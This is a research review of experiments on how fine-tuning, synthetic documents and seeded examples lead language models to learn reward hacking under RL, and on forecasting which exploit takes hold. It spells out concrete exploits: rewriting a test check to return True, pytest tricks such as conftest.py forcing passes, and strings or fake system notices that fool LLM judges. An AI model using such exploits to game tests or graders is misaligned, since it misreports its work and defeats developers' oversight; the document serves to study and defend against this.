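Fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge that an exploit exists, its skill in carrying the exploit out, or its willingness to use it unprompted. Willingness here means how likely the model is to use the exploit when it has the knowledge and skill to do so. Researchers can test knowledge by asking general questions and counting how often the model mentions the exploit. Few studies test all three, so it is often unclear which of them the fine-tuning changed.

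### A few bad examples among thousands

In Countdown-Code, the environment built by Khalifa and colleagues, a model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and test.py holds the function that checks it. The model returns both files in full, so it can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the check. Nothing in the prompt forbids changing test.py.

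Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without preparing them. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six had the same reward and write access but got better at the puzzles instead. A defender of the reward account could argue that some of them would have found the exploit in longer runs.

Khalifa and colleagues then collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model made by OpenAI, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally rewrote the check without being asked to. The researchers used the 15,599 solutions to fine-tune the six models that had not hacked, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

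All six still had hack rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so the researchers also removed the hacks from the set and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest.

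| Preparation of Qwen2.5-7B | Hacks among the examples | Result of the same reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Did not learn to hack |
| Fine-tuning, hacks removed | 0 | Hacking stayed near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the full set | About 190 | 96% hacking |

The last two rows differ only in about 190 examples. In the middle row, the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. An override would also have earned the reward on the remaining 22%, but the model never found it during training. This is strong evidence for the reach account, at least for one model and one exploit.

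The examples probably changed the models' willingness more than their skill, since the override is a one-line function that returns True, which a 7-billion-parameter model can presumably write. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence explaining the loophole to the training prompt, and the fine-tuned models hacked almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, hacking almost disappeared, even though the models certainly knew the exploit and could carry it out. Asking the models to override the check before any fine-tuning would have shown whether they had the skill from the start.

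The researchers built sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and fine-tuned three small models on them.

| Model | Hacking late in training, 5% hacks | Hacking late in training, 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking began latest when 5% of the examples were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks caused the difference. But because the total was fixed, the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so this test cannot separate the two. A comparison across their experiments favours the share. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, and about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on only 100 among 2,000. However, the larger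 set also contained far more honest solutions, which may explain the difference instead.

Results from Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. The model hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% when it was first trained on 2,000 examples, 5% of which were hacks. Apparently the 1,900 honest examples discouraged hacking more than the 100 hacks encouraged it.

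The examples may also influence which exploit a model adopts. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote test.py in nearly all of its hacks, much as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without fine-tuning, never touched test.py and changed the target in every hack. In one puzzle with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it tried three expressions, decided that the puzzle might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, the last result it had reached. A model could easily stumble on this exploit after an honest failure, because it only has to replace the target with a result it already has.

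But the two models differ in size as well as in preparation. The researchers also trained all of the 3B model's weights, but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. So the comparison does not show that fine-tuning determined the form of the hack. A better test would compare the hacks of a single model with and without fine-tuning.

### Equal skill, unequal willingness

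EleutherAI had the opposite problem, a model family that did not start using exploits. Its testbed has a separate faulty checker for each of 26 types of exploit, plus one secure checker for comparison. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a certain string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code alters the inputs the checker uses to compute the expected answers. Every problem description contains a disguised hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

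The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checkers accepted.

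EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 35% | About 25% |

When asked to find exploits, the two models did equally well, so they seem to have had similar skill. When not asked, GPT-OSS, which belongs to a family of open models from OpenAI, hacked at least five times as often as the other model. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. In a few cases, the fine-tuning examples seem to have added skill too. For instance, neither model managed an exploit that involved replacing mock functionality until it was fine-tuned.

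EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's reluctance after fine-tuning and its slow learning under reinforcement learning have the same cause. This is plausible, but the post doesn't include a reinforcement learning run on GPT-OSS for comparison. The environment may also contribute to the slow learning, because its 26 exploits are spread over about 750 problems, so each exploit earns reward on only about 29 problems.

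### Reading about exploits

A demonstration of an exploit gives a model knowledge of the exploit, the skill to carry it out and an example of willingness to use it. Text that only describes the exploit should come closer to changing knowledge alone, though such descriptions often also express an attitude towards it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used text to change a model's attitude to reward hacking. They generated two sets of fictional documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set, Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains a demonstration of reward hacking. They trained a version of Claude Haiku on one set or the other, then taught it only how to format its answers.

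They then gave the models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which included comments explaining that a program could overwrite the test function. The model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set and 0.01% for the model trained on the anti-hacking documents. Only the model trained on the pro-hacking documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. The prompt described the flaw to all the models, so the pro-hacking documents probably worked by making the model more willing to exploit it.

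At 256 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.03% gives one working override about every 13 steps, which might be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Hu, Wright and colleagues did not train on that task, but they found that realistic further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced the overwriting to zero or close to it. They also built a small reinforcement learning environment from milder temptations, such as a request for a flattering phone review, where the model could exaggerate. Every model hacked more after training in this environment, whichever documents it had seen, so the pro-hacking text was evidently not needed for the increase. That text mainly made the model reason about reward more often.

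MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied the method in real training environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The study is best known for finding that Anthropic models which learned to hack also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They report that the original models learned about specific hacks before or during training on Anthropic's production coding tasks, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents mixed into earlier training. Because the models were given this knowledge, the study can't show whether they would have found the hacks without it.

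The hacks exploit pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. A program can end the test process with a success code before any test has run. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything. Or it can add a configuration file, conftest.py, that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

Golechha and colleagues tested two sizes each of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, and GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In another version, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 documents and removed any mention of hacks from the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

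The group also tested the models after training them on the documents and before reinforcement learning. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents named one of the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding tasks with no hints, they hacked at a very low rate, and the original models never did. The documents had therefore taught the models about the hacks without making them use the hacks often, but for Olmo that low rate was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

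It is less clear why reading the documents was not enough for GPT-OSS. These models can learn the hacks, because they did so whenever the prompt described them. OpenAI had already trained them as assistants before they read the documents, whereas the Olmo models had no such training, so this earlier training may have made GPT-OSS less willing to hack. The result is also surprising given EleutherAI's, in which GPT-OSS began hacking after only 371 examples. The simplest explanation is that demonstrations increase a model's willingness to hack much more than descriptions do, although the two groups used different tasks and tested different things.

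Golechha and colleagues did not include a run in which the hacks worked and the models had no added knowledge of them. Their comparison runs disabled the hacks instead. The original models produced no hacks before training, which suggests that hacking would at least have started slowly without the added knowledge.

Golechha and colleagues also trained the smaller Olmo model six times with the same hacks described in the prompt, varying only the attitude toward hacking in the closing instruction. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the instruction encouraged hacking and latest when the instruction discouraged it.

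Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training environments. In nearly every run, the model then hacked within 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. Jose and Stastny credit both the facts in the documents and their approving tone. The prompts also contained hints about the hacks, so the tone may well have mattered more than the facts. With or without the documents, honest solutions could earn little reward because the researchers had deliberately made the test cases wrong.

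Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems and showed it only the problem statements, yet it found the pytest hacks without added knowledge. Hacking rose above 25% of attempts at about step 164 and stayed above that level. The model's training data included a lot of code and probably a lot about pytest, so it may already have had the knowledge that other researchers supplied. Added text therefore isn't necessary for this model, and in other experiments its main effect may be to make hacking start early enough to appear in a training run of practical length.

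### Different models, different exploits

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three hacks to create misbehaving agents for experiments on how hacking spreads. Their training was also a good test of whether the reward determines which exploit a model adopts. They trained four models on documents about the hacks and then with GRPO on very hard programming problems. The type of documents, the problems and the training recipe were the same for every model, and the reward for passing the tests was the same for all three hacks.

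| Model | Main exploit after training |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Ending the test process early |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ending the test process early |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Ending the test process early, but later and less often |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Adding a conftest.py file |

Ending the process takes one line of code, while the conftest.py hack needs a second file with working instructions for pytest. The reward doesn't favor the longer hack, so the difference must come from the models or from chance. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would show which.

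When Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt instead of in documents, all four models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly ended the process early. So the way a model learns about exploits may also influence which one it adopts. But the runs with documents also differed in other ways, because the models started from a raw state, wrote twice as many attempts per problem and had a KL penalty.

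The documents in this study describe reward hacking as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers want, but the models still learned to hack. Prohibiting hacking in the prompt delayed it and reduced it somewhat but did not prevent it. Knowing about an exploit therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn it, even when the text that supplies the knowledge discourages its use, provided that the policy occasionally tries the exploit and the reward reinforces it.

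Llama-3.1-8B is on this list although it had resisted hacking in Countdown-Code, even after seeing demonstrations, so its resistance was evidently not a fixed trait. Hacking most likely faced less competition from honest solutions here, because hardly any honest attempt at these programming problems earned a reward, whereas Llama could improve at the arithmetic puzzles in Countdown-Code without hacking.

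Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning without the documents, but used them to measure how often other agents copied hacks from the models' code. The rate was near zero, which suggests that the models hacked little. This evidence is indirect, because agents may also ignore the hacks they see.

### From one exploit to another

If learning one exploit brings others within reach, a designer who fixes loopholes one at a time may never keep up. Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this kind of transfer in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to a review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained language models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. The models later rewrote their own reward function in an environment where they had never trained,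 though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining them to behave well in the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review takes the low rate as a sign that such transfer is rare, not that the models lacked the ability. It also warns that ordinary training may never include such a series of environments.

Newer experiments have found larger effects between exploits that have little in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Sycophancy training doesn't teach a model how to game tests, so the model must already have had that skill, and the training presumably made it more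 willing to use it.

Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown-Code models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems with visible and hidden tests. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. On harder problems from LeetCode, the highest share was 14%. The models hacked HumanEval by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, whereas the fine-tuned 7B model had rewritten the check in Countdown-Code.

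These shares exclude programs that fail the visible tests. If training on arithmetic made a model worse at programming, fewer honest programs would pass, and the share of hacks would rise even if their number did not. This is less worrying because the 7B model's share on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% as Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty for hacking during the arithmetic training. So the transfer depended at least partly on how much that training rewarded hacking.

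Skill at finding loopholes can also transfer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to find loopholes in sets of rules. The best version trained only on historical regulations beat models trained directly on two sets of invented rules, finding over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in those sets. However, direct training was a weak baseline on one set, the fictional rules, where it found 52% of the loopholes, while the paper's best-of-N method, which relies on repeated sampling, found 61%.

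The most direct evidence on switching between exploits comes from Beigi and colleagues. At about step 180, when their model was hacking in roughly 40% of attempts, they made copies of it and left a different one of the three pytest hacks open in each, blocking the other two without telling the models. After 60 more steps, the open hack appeared in 49% to 61% of each copy's attempts and made up 85% to 91% of its hacks. This shows that training easily moves a model between exploits once it hacks regularly. However, the model may already have been using all three hacks before it was copied, in which case none of the copies had to discover a new one.

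In another copy, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They attribute the quick return to an understanding of the reward's flaws that survived training on the complete tests. There is also a simpler explanation: the policy was still sampling the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it quickly. Its 3% rate was more than 30 times the 0.09% at which Qwen3-4B started in the LeetCode environment.

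## Seeding experiments that set frequency against reward

Most of the fine-tuning experiments changed how often a model used an exploit without measuring how reliably the exploit earned reward. Lyu and colleagues measured both for 14 kinds of degenerate answer before training, and varied the frequency of each kind without changing the reward. This is the most direct test so far of whether a policy's own behaviour determines which loophole it exploits first.

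### Two judges with similar flaws

The study takes up a puzzle from earlier work on judges that compare a policy's answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used two such judges, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a copy they had trained to grade more accurately. A 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge after about 450 training iterations, by answering with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of gibberish. The same starting policy learned no such exploit when trained against the less accurate judge.

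Yet when Huang and colleagues gave both judges answers made only of symbols, the less accurate judge accepted 24% of them and the more accurate one accepted 30%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the less accurate judge. This is hard to believe, because the same policy exploited the more accurate one by printing a brace, which takes no skill. Testing what a judge accepts also doesn't measure how often the policy produces each kind of answer.

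### Fourteen patterns at three doses

Lyu and colleagues took 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues. The last came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that judges often accept generic openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Other patterns include the bare word "True", gibberish, and sentences that assert that the answer is correct.

For each judge and pattern, they measured the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of problems on which the judge accepts a given wrong answer as correct. They used 471 problems and seven judges. These are the results for two patterns and five of the judges:

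| Judge | FPR of "{" | FPR of "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 3% |

The false positive rate (FPR) depends heavily on the exact string. A pattern's standard string can have an FPR up to 67 percentage points away from the average for similar strings. The two judges in the puzzle had about the same FPR on a mixture of symbols, but on a single brace their FPRs were 13% and 63%.

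The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produces any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by fine-tuning. They collected 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some of them with the pattern strings. They divided the patterns at random into three groups and prepared three starting policies. In each policy, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. These doses rotated among the groups from one policy to the next, so each pattern received every dose once, whatever its FPR. Without this rotation, frequency and reward might be correlated, for example because judges accept formats that policies already produce often.

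They then measured how often each pattern appeared in 4,000 sample answers from each policy on each set of problems. During reinforcement learning, the reward came only from the judge, while a rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest *exposure*:

exposure = propensity × FPR

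Exposure times the number of rollouts per step gives the number of rewarded exploits to expect at each step, as long as the policy has not changed. Consider one of their policies with the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 256 rollouts per step:

| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 0.0246 × 0.69 × 256 ≈ 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 0.0066 × 0.86 × 256 ≈ 1.5 |

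A use of "Thought process:" is more likely to earn a reward than a use of the brace, but the policy writes the brace almost four times as often. The brace should therefore earn about three times as many rewards at first, and it did take hold first, at step 40.

All these quantities are available before training, unlike the odds ratio that Wang and colleagues related to onset.

### The 36 main runs

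Four judges each graded runs from all three starting policies, on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. Another nine runs used three further judges on hard problems, and three control runs used policies fine-tuned without any patterns. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs.

| Measure | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern took hold first (of 12) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
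| FPR | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to take hold had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pattern that took hold above a randomly chosen pattern that did not. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figures cover the 24 runs with the original four judges, in which nine patterns took hold and 327 did not.

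FPR does well on this measure partly because many of the 327 comparisons are easy. If a judge never accepts a pattern, training will not reinforce it, and any score that includes FPR will rank that pattern low. Choosing among the flaws a judge does have is harder, which is why FPR picked the right pattern in only half of the 12 runs.

Results from the strictest and most lenient judges show that an exploit must be both frequent enough and rewarded to take hold. With xVerify, which accepts almost none of the strings, no exploit took hold even though the policy used some of the strings in about 4% of its answers. Qwen3.6 accepts a lone brace on 85% of problems, but the policy did not exploit it in the run whose starting policy had seen the brace in only 0.3% of its examples. Lyu and colleagues predicted that result before training.

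Exposure also largely explains why, on hard problems, more policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge. All three starting policies came to exploit it, but only one came to exploit the less accurate judge. Only that policy had a pattern whose exposure to the less accurate judge exceeded 1.92 expected rewards per step, the lowest level at which an exploit took hold in the main runs.

The evidence that a higher dose makes exploitation more likely is weaker. In the 24 runs, none of the patterns seeded at 0.3% took hold, compared with two of 112 cases at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. The trend is in the predicted direction, but its p-value was 0.056, so if dose had no effect, a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in 18. The test had little power because all nine cases involved the same four patterns, and even the most favourable result possible would have had a p-value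 of 0.017.

### When frequency and reward disagree

In the main runs, the seeded strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the policies started with far more junk than a developer would tolerate, and 14 patterns competed at once. To address these weaknesses, Lyu and colleagues prepared six more policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher FPR.

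An *authority claim* is a statement that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer. An *empty proof* is a statement that the answer is correct and a promise to prove it with theorems. A *fake system notice* is a made-up system message instructing the grader to return a positive verdict. Each pair had two runs, so most entries are ranges.

| Pair | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step | First to take hold |
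|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| Empty proof | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | Neither |
| | | | | |
| "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
| "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | Neither |
| | | | | |
| Empty proof | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
| Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | Neither |

The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. Predicting from FPR alone would have given the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and predicting from propensity alone would have done so in the last two. The first four runs also provide the test that the reach account needed, because the more common exploit spread first despite earning less reward per use. With the same judge, the empty proof lost to the authority claim but beat the fake system notice, so whether it took hold first depended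 on how often the policy wrote it and which pattern it competed against.

The two-pattern runs also add independent evidence, because each began from its own starting policy. The 12 main runs with an exploit shared only three starting policies, so they do not amount to 12 separate tests. Exposure gave the correct prediction for all nine starting policies, FPR for two and propensity for four.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the two measures clearly disagreed, and they abandoned another pair because its ranking was too uncertain. In every run, the winning pattern had more than twice the exposure of the other, so the runs do not show whether exposure can separate close competitors. The data also do not establish that a simple product is the best formula, because giving propensity anywhere from about half to one and two-thirds times the weight of FPR would have picked the same 12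 winners in the main runs.

Exposure also roughly predicts when an exploit takes hold. In the main runs, the onset step was almost inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time, as expected if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. For the six two-pattern runs, this relationship predicted onsets between steps 59 and 84, but the exploits took hold between steps 40 and 60. All six onsets fell within their prediction ranges, but the ranges were wide. One, for example, ran from step 33 to step 117.

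### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Hard problems were those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. Each of the 12 main runs on easy problems had a matching run on hard problems, with the same judge and starting policy. In seven of these pairs, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in the other five it took hold in neither run. Patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step did not spread on easy problems, but an exploit took hold on hard problems at 1.92 per step.

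The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern answers in both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% on easy ones. The advantage formula therefore gives a rewarded exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

That comparison understates the difference, because it leaves out the exploits that the judge rejects. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all the answers, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly proportional to

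(FPR − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For a pattern with an FPR of 70%, this quantity is about 1.2 when *q* is 22% and about 0.1 when *q* is 64%. Multiplying it by propensity gives a score with an AUROC of 0.993, higher than exposure's, mainly because the score ranks the unsuccessful patterns on easy problems lower. It picks the same first exploit in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same principle from a mathematical model of GRPO, in which behaviours that earn more than the group average become more common and the rest decline. The model also predicts that training will eliminate wrong answers whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and that the judge's errors only slow this down. The judges that Lyu and colleagues exploited easily met that condition, with balanced accuracies (the average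 of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) of at least 93%.

The model reaches its optimistic result by giving all wrong answers the same false positive rate. A real judge can reject nearly every ordinary mistake and still accept a brace on 69% of problems. A policy also can't produce a correct answer at will on a hard problem. It can either try to solve the problem, which might succeed one time in five, or print the brace.

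One uncertainty is that the hard and easy sets mixed two problem collections in different proportions. The gap in acceptance rates remains within the larger collection, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on either collection alone.

Difficulty may also make models more likely to try an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and hacking generally rose with difficulty. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used exploits on the standard tasks but did so on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder versions, respectively. Hard problems in ordinary training could therefore make a model more likely to try an exploit, as well as increase the advantage the exploit receives each time it is rewarded.

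### Blocking a pattern by rule

Developers who discover a loophole usually close it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four main runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge's verdict. They chose runs in which exposure and FPR predicted different patterns, and recorded their own predictions beforehand.

In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the same exploit still took hold first. A developer who had audited only the judge would have fixed its worst flaw without any benefit. In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first. A different exploit took hold within 10 steps of when the original had in one run, and within 20 steps in the other.

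Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, propensity in two and FPR in none. In the run that exposure got wrong, the fake system notice had the highest exposure but never spread, and the authority claim spread instead. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% of all the policy's answers that it already accepted. It accepted authority claims 61% of the time, so each use of the notice gained only about a ninth as much advantage as an authority claim.

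This explains why the notice failed, but not why the authority claim beat the empty proof. The empty proof had a much higher FPR and slightly higher exposure (2.15 expected rewards per step, against 2.04 for the authority claim). The exposures were close enough that the outcome may have been chance.

### Later takeovers

A later exploit can replace the first one to take hold. In the example with the brace and "Thought process:", the brace took hold first in both runs. "Thought process:" took hold 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace in both.

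Group averages explain this too. At the start, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so both patterns did much better than average and the more common one was rewarded more often. Once the brace made up most of each group, the average rose towards the brace's FPR of 69%. The brace then had almost no advantage over the average, while "Thought process:", with an FPR of 86%, still did.

Six runs in the whole study had a later takeover of this kind, and the later pattern had the higher FPR in all six. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when several correct methods earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. Similarly, if two exploits have equal FPRs, the one that is more common early on should stay ahead.

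A higher FPR helps a pattern only if the policy still produces it. Two runs with the authority claim and the empty proof had the same judge, the same doses and nearly the same starting propensities. In one, the empty proof took hold 20 steps after the authority claim and replaced it. In the other, the empty proof disappeared from the policy's answers before it could benefit, and the authority claim remained dominant. The reward therefore has more influence on the final exploit than on the first, but it can select only among the patterns that survive early training.

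### Without seeding

The original policy used the 14 patterns so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 instances per step. This is about 1/70 of the lowest level at which any exploit took hold first. No exploit took hold in the unseeded runs, which fits the theory but provides no examples of exploits that arise naturally. If the relationship between exposure and onset held that far outside the measured range, the first exploit would take about 11,000 steps to appear, but the runs lasted only 300.

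The policy used by Huang and colleagues found the brace in only about 450 iterations without seeding. It was larger and had not been trained as an assistant, so it may have produced such answers more often from the start. Training may also have made them more common before any were rewarded. Lyu and colleagues studied a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

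Their predictions also compare exploits within a run, and starting frequency is less informative about differences between runs. *SimHack* reports that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach the point where most of its attempts are hacks than one that rarely hacks. Changing the learning rate, number of rollouts or problem order also changed the onset of hacking for the same starting policy.

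Measuring exposure requires a list of candidate exploits, and the 14 patterns were already known. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an exploit that would not have been on the list. Qwen3-4B was training on general-knowledge questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. At about step 400, the accuracy GPT-4o reported on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers it marked correct contained the reference answer. Qwen3-4B had learned a style of headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. Three other models and every other mixture of rewards in the same project showed nothing unusual.

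## Forecasts and searches made before an exploit takes over

Before training makes any exploit common, a developer may want to know which ones the policy can reach. The simplest method is to sample many responses from the starting policy and count the exploits.

### What an empty sample rules out

If the policy exploits with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts contain no exploit is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A developer who sees no exploits in *n* samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. How reassuring this is depends on the length of the training run. The last column below applies the bound to a run of 76,800 rollouts, the length Lyu and colleagues used.

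| Samples without an exploit | Upper bound on the rate | Exploits still possible in the run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 23 |
| 76,800 | 0.004% | 3 |
| 230,400 | 0.0013% | 1 |

To lower the bound to one expected exploit, the developer has to sample three times as many responses as the training run will. Even then, the policy could have a 63% chance of producing at least one exploit during training.

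Sampling takes less compute than training because the model only has to generate responses, so large samples are feasible. For *SimHack*, the researchers drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 programming problems, or about a million in all, which is about 17 times as many as their average training run used. If no response in a sample of that size contained a given exploit, the upper bound on its average rate would be three in a million. The upper bound for any single problem would still be 0.3%, though, and being fairly common on a few problems may be enough for an exploit to take over during training.

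The bound also covers only the policy as it was when sampled and only the exploits that the developer's detector recognises. Because it contains no information about the reward, a developer who finds exploits in the sample still has to check whether they would earn reward.

### Supplying the first words of the reasoning

In another post, EleutherAI tries to estimate exploit rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling, by making exploits artificially common and then correcting for the increase. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 responses, a model begins its reasoning by asking how the checker works, and that it exploits the checker in 40% of these. It then reaches the exploit this way in four of every million responses, so a developer would need about 250,000 ordinary samples to see one case. If the developer writes the opening question and lets the model continue, a few dozen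 samples are enough to measure the 40% rate. Multiplying that rate by the opening's probability gives the same four in a million.

Since a response can open in many ways, the method, called importance sampling, draws openings from some other source and weights the results:

p̂ = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/m_t) Σ_i E_t(x_i) · p_n(y_i | t) / q_n(y_i | t)

Here T is a set of problems and m_t is the number of attempts at problem *t*. Each attempt has an opening y_i of *n* words and a completion x_i, and E_t(x_i) is 1 if the completion contains a working exploit and 0 otherwise. The fraction divides the opening's probability under the model being studied by its probability under the source. If the source writes the opening above in 20% of its responses, each exploit that follows it counts as 0.00005 of an exploit.

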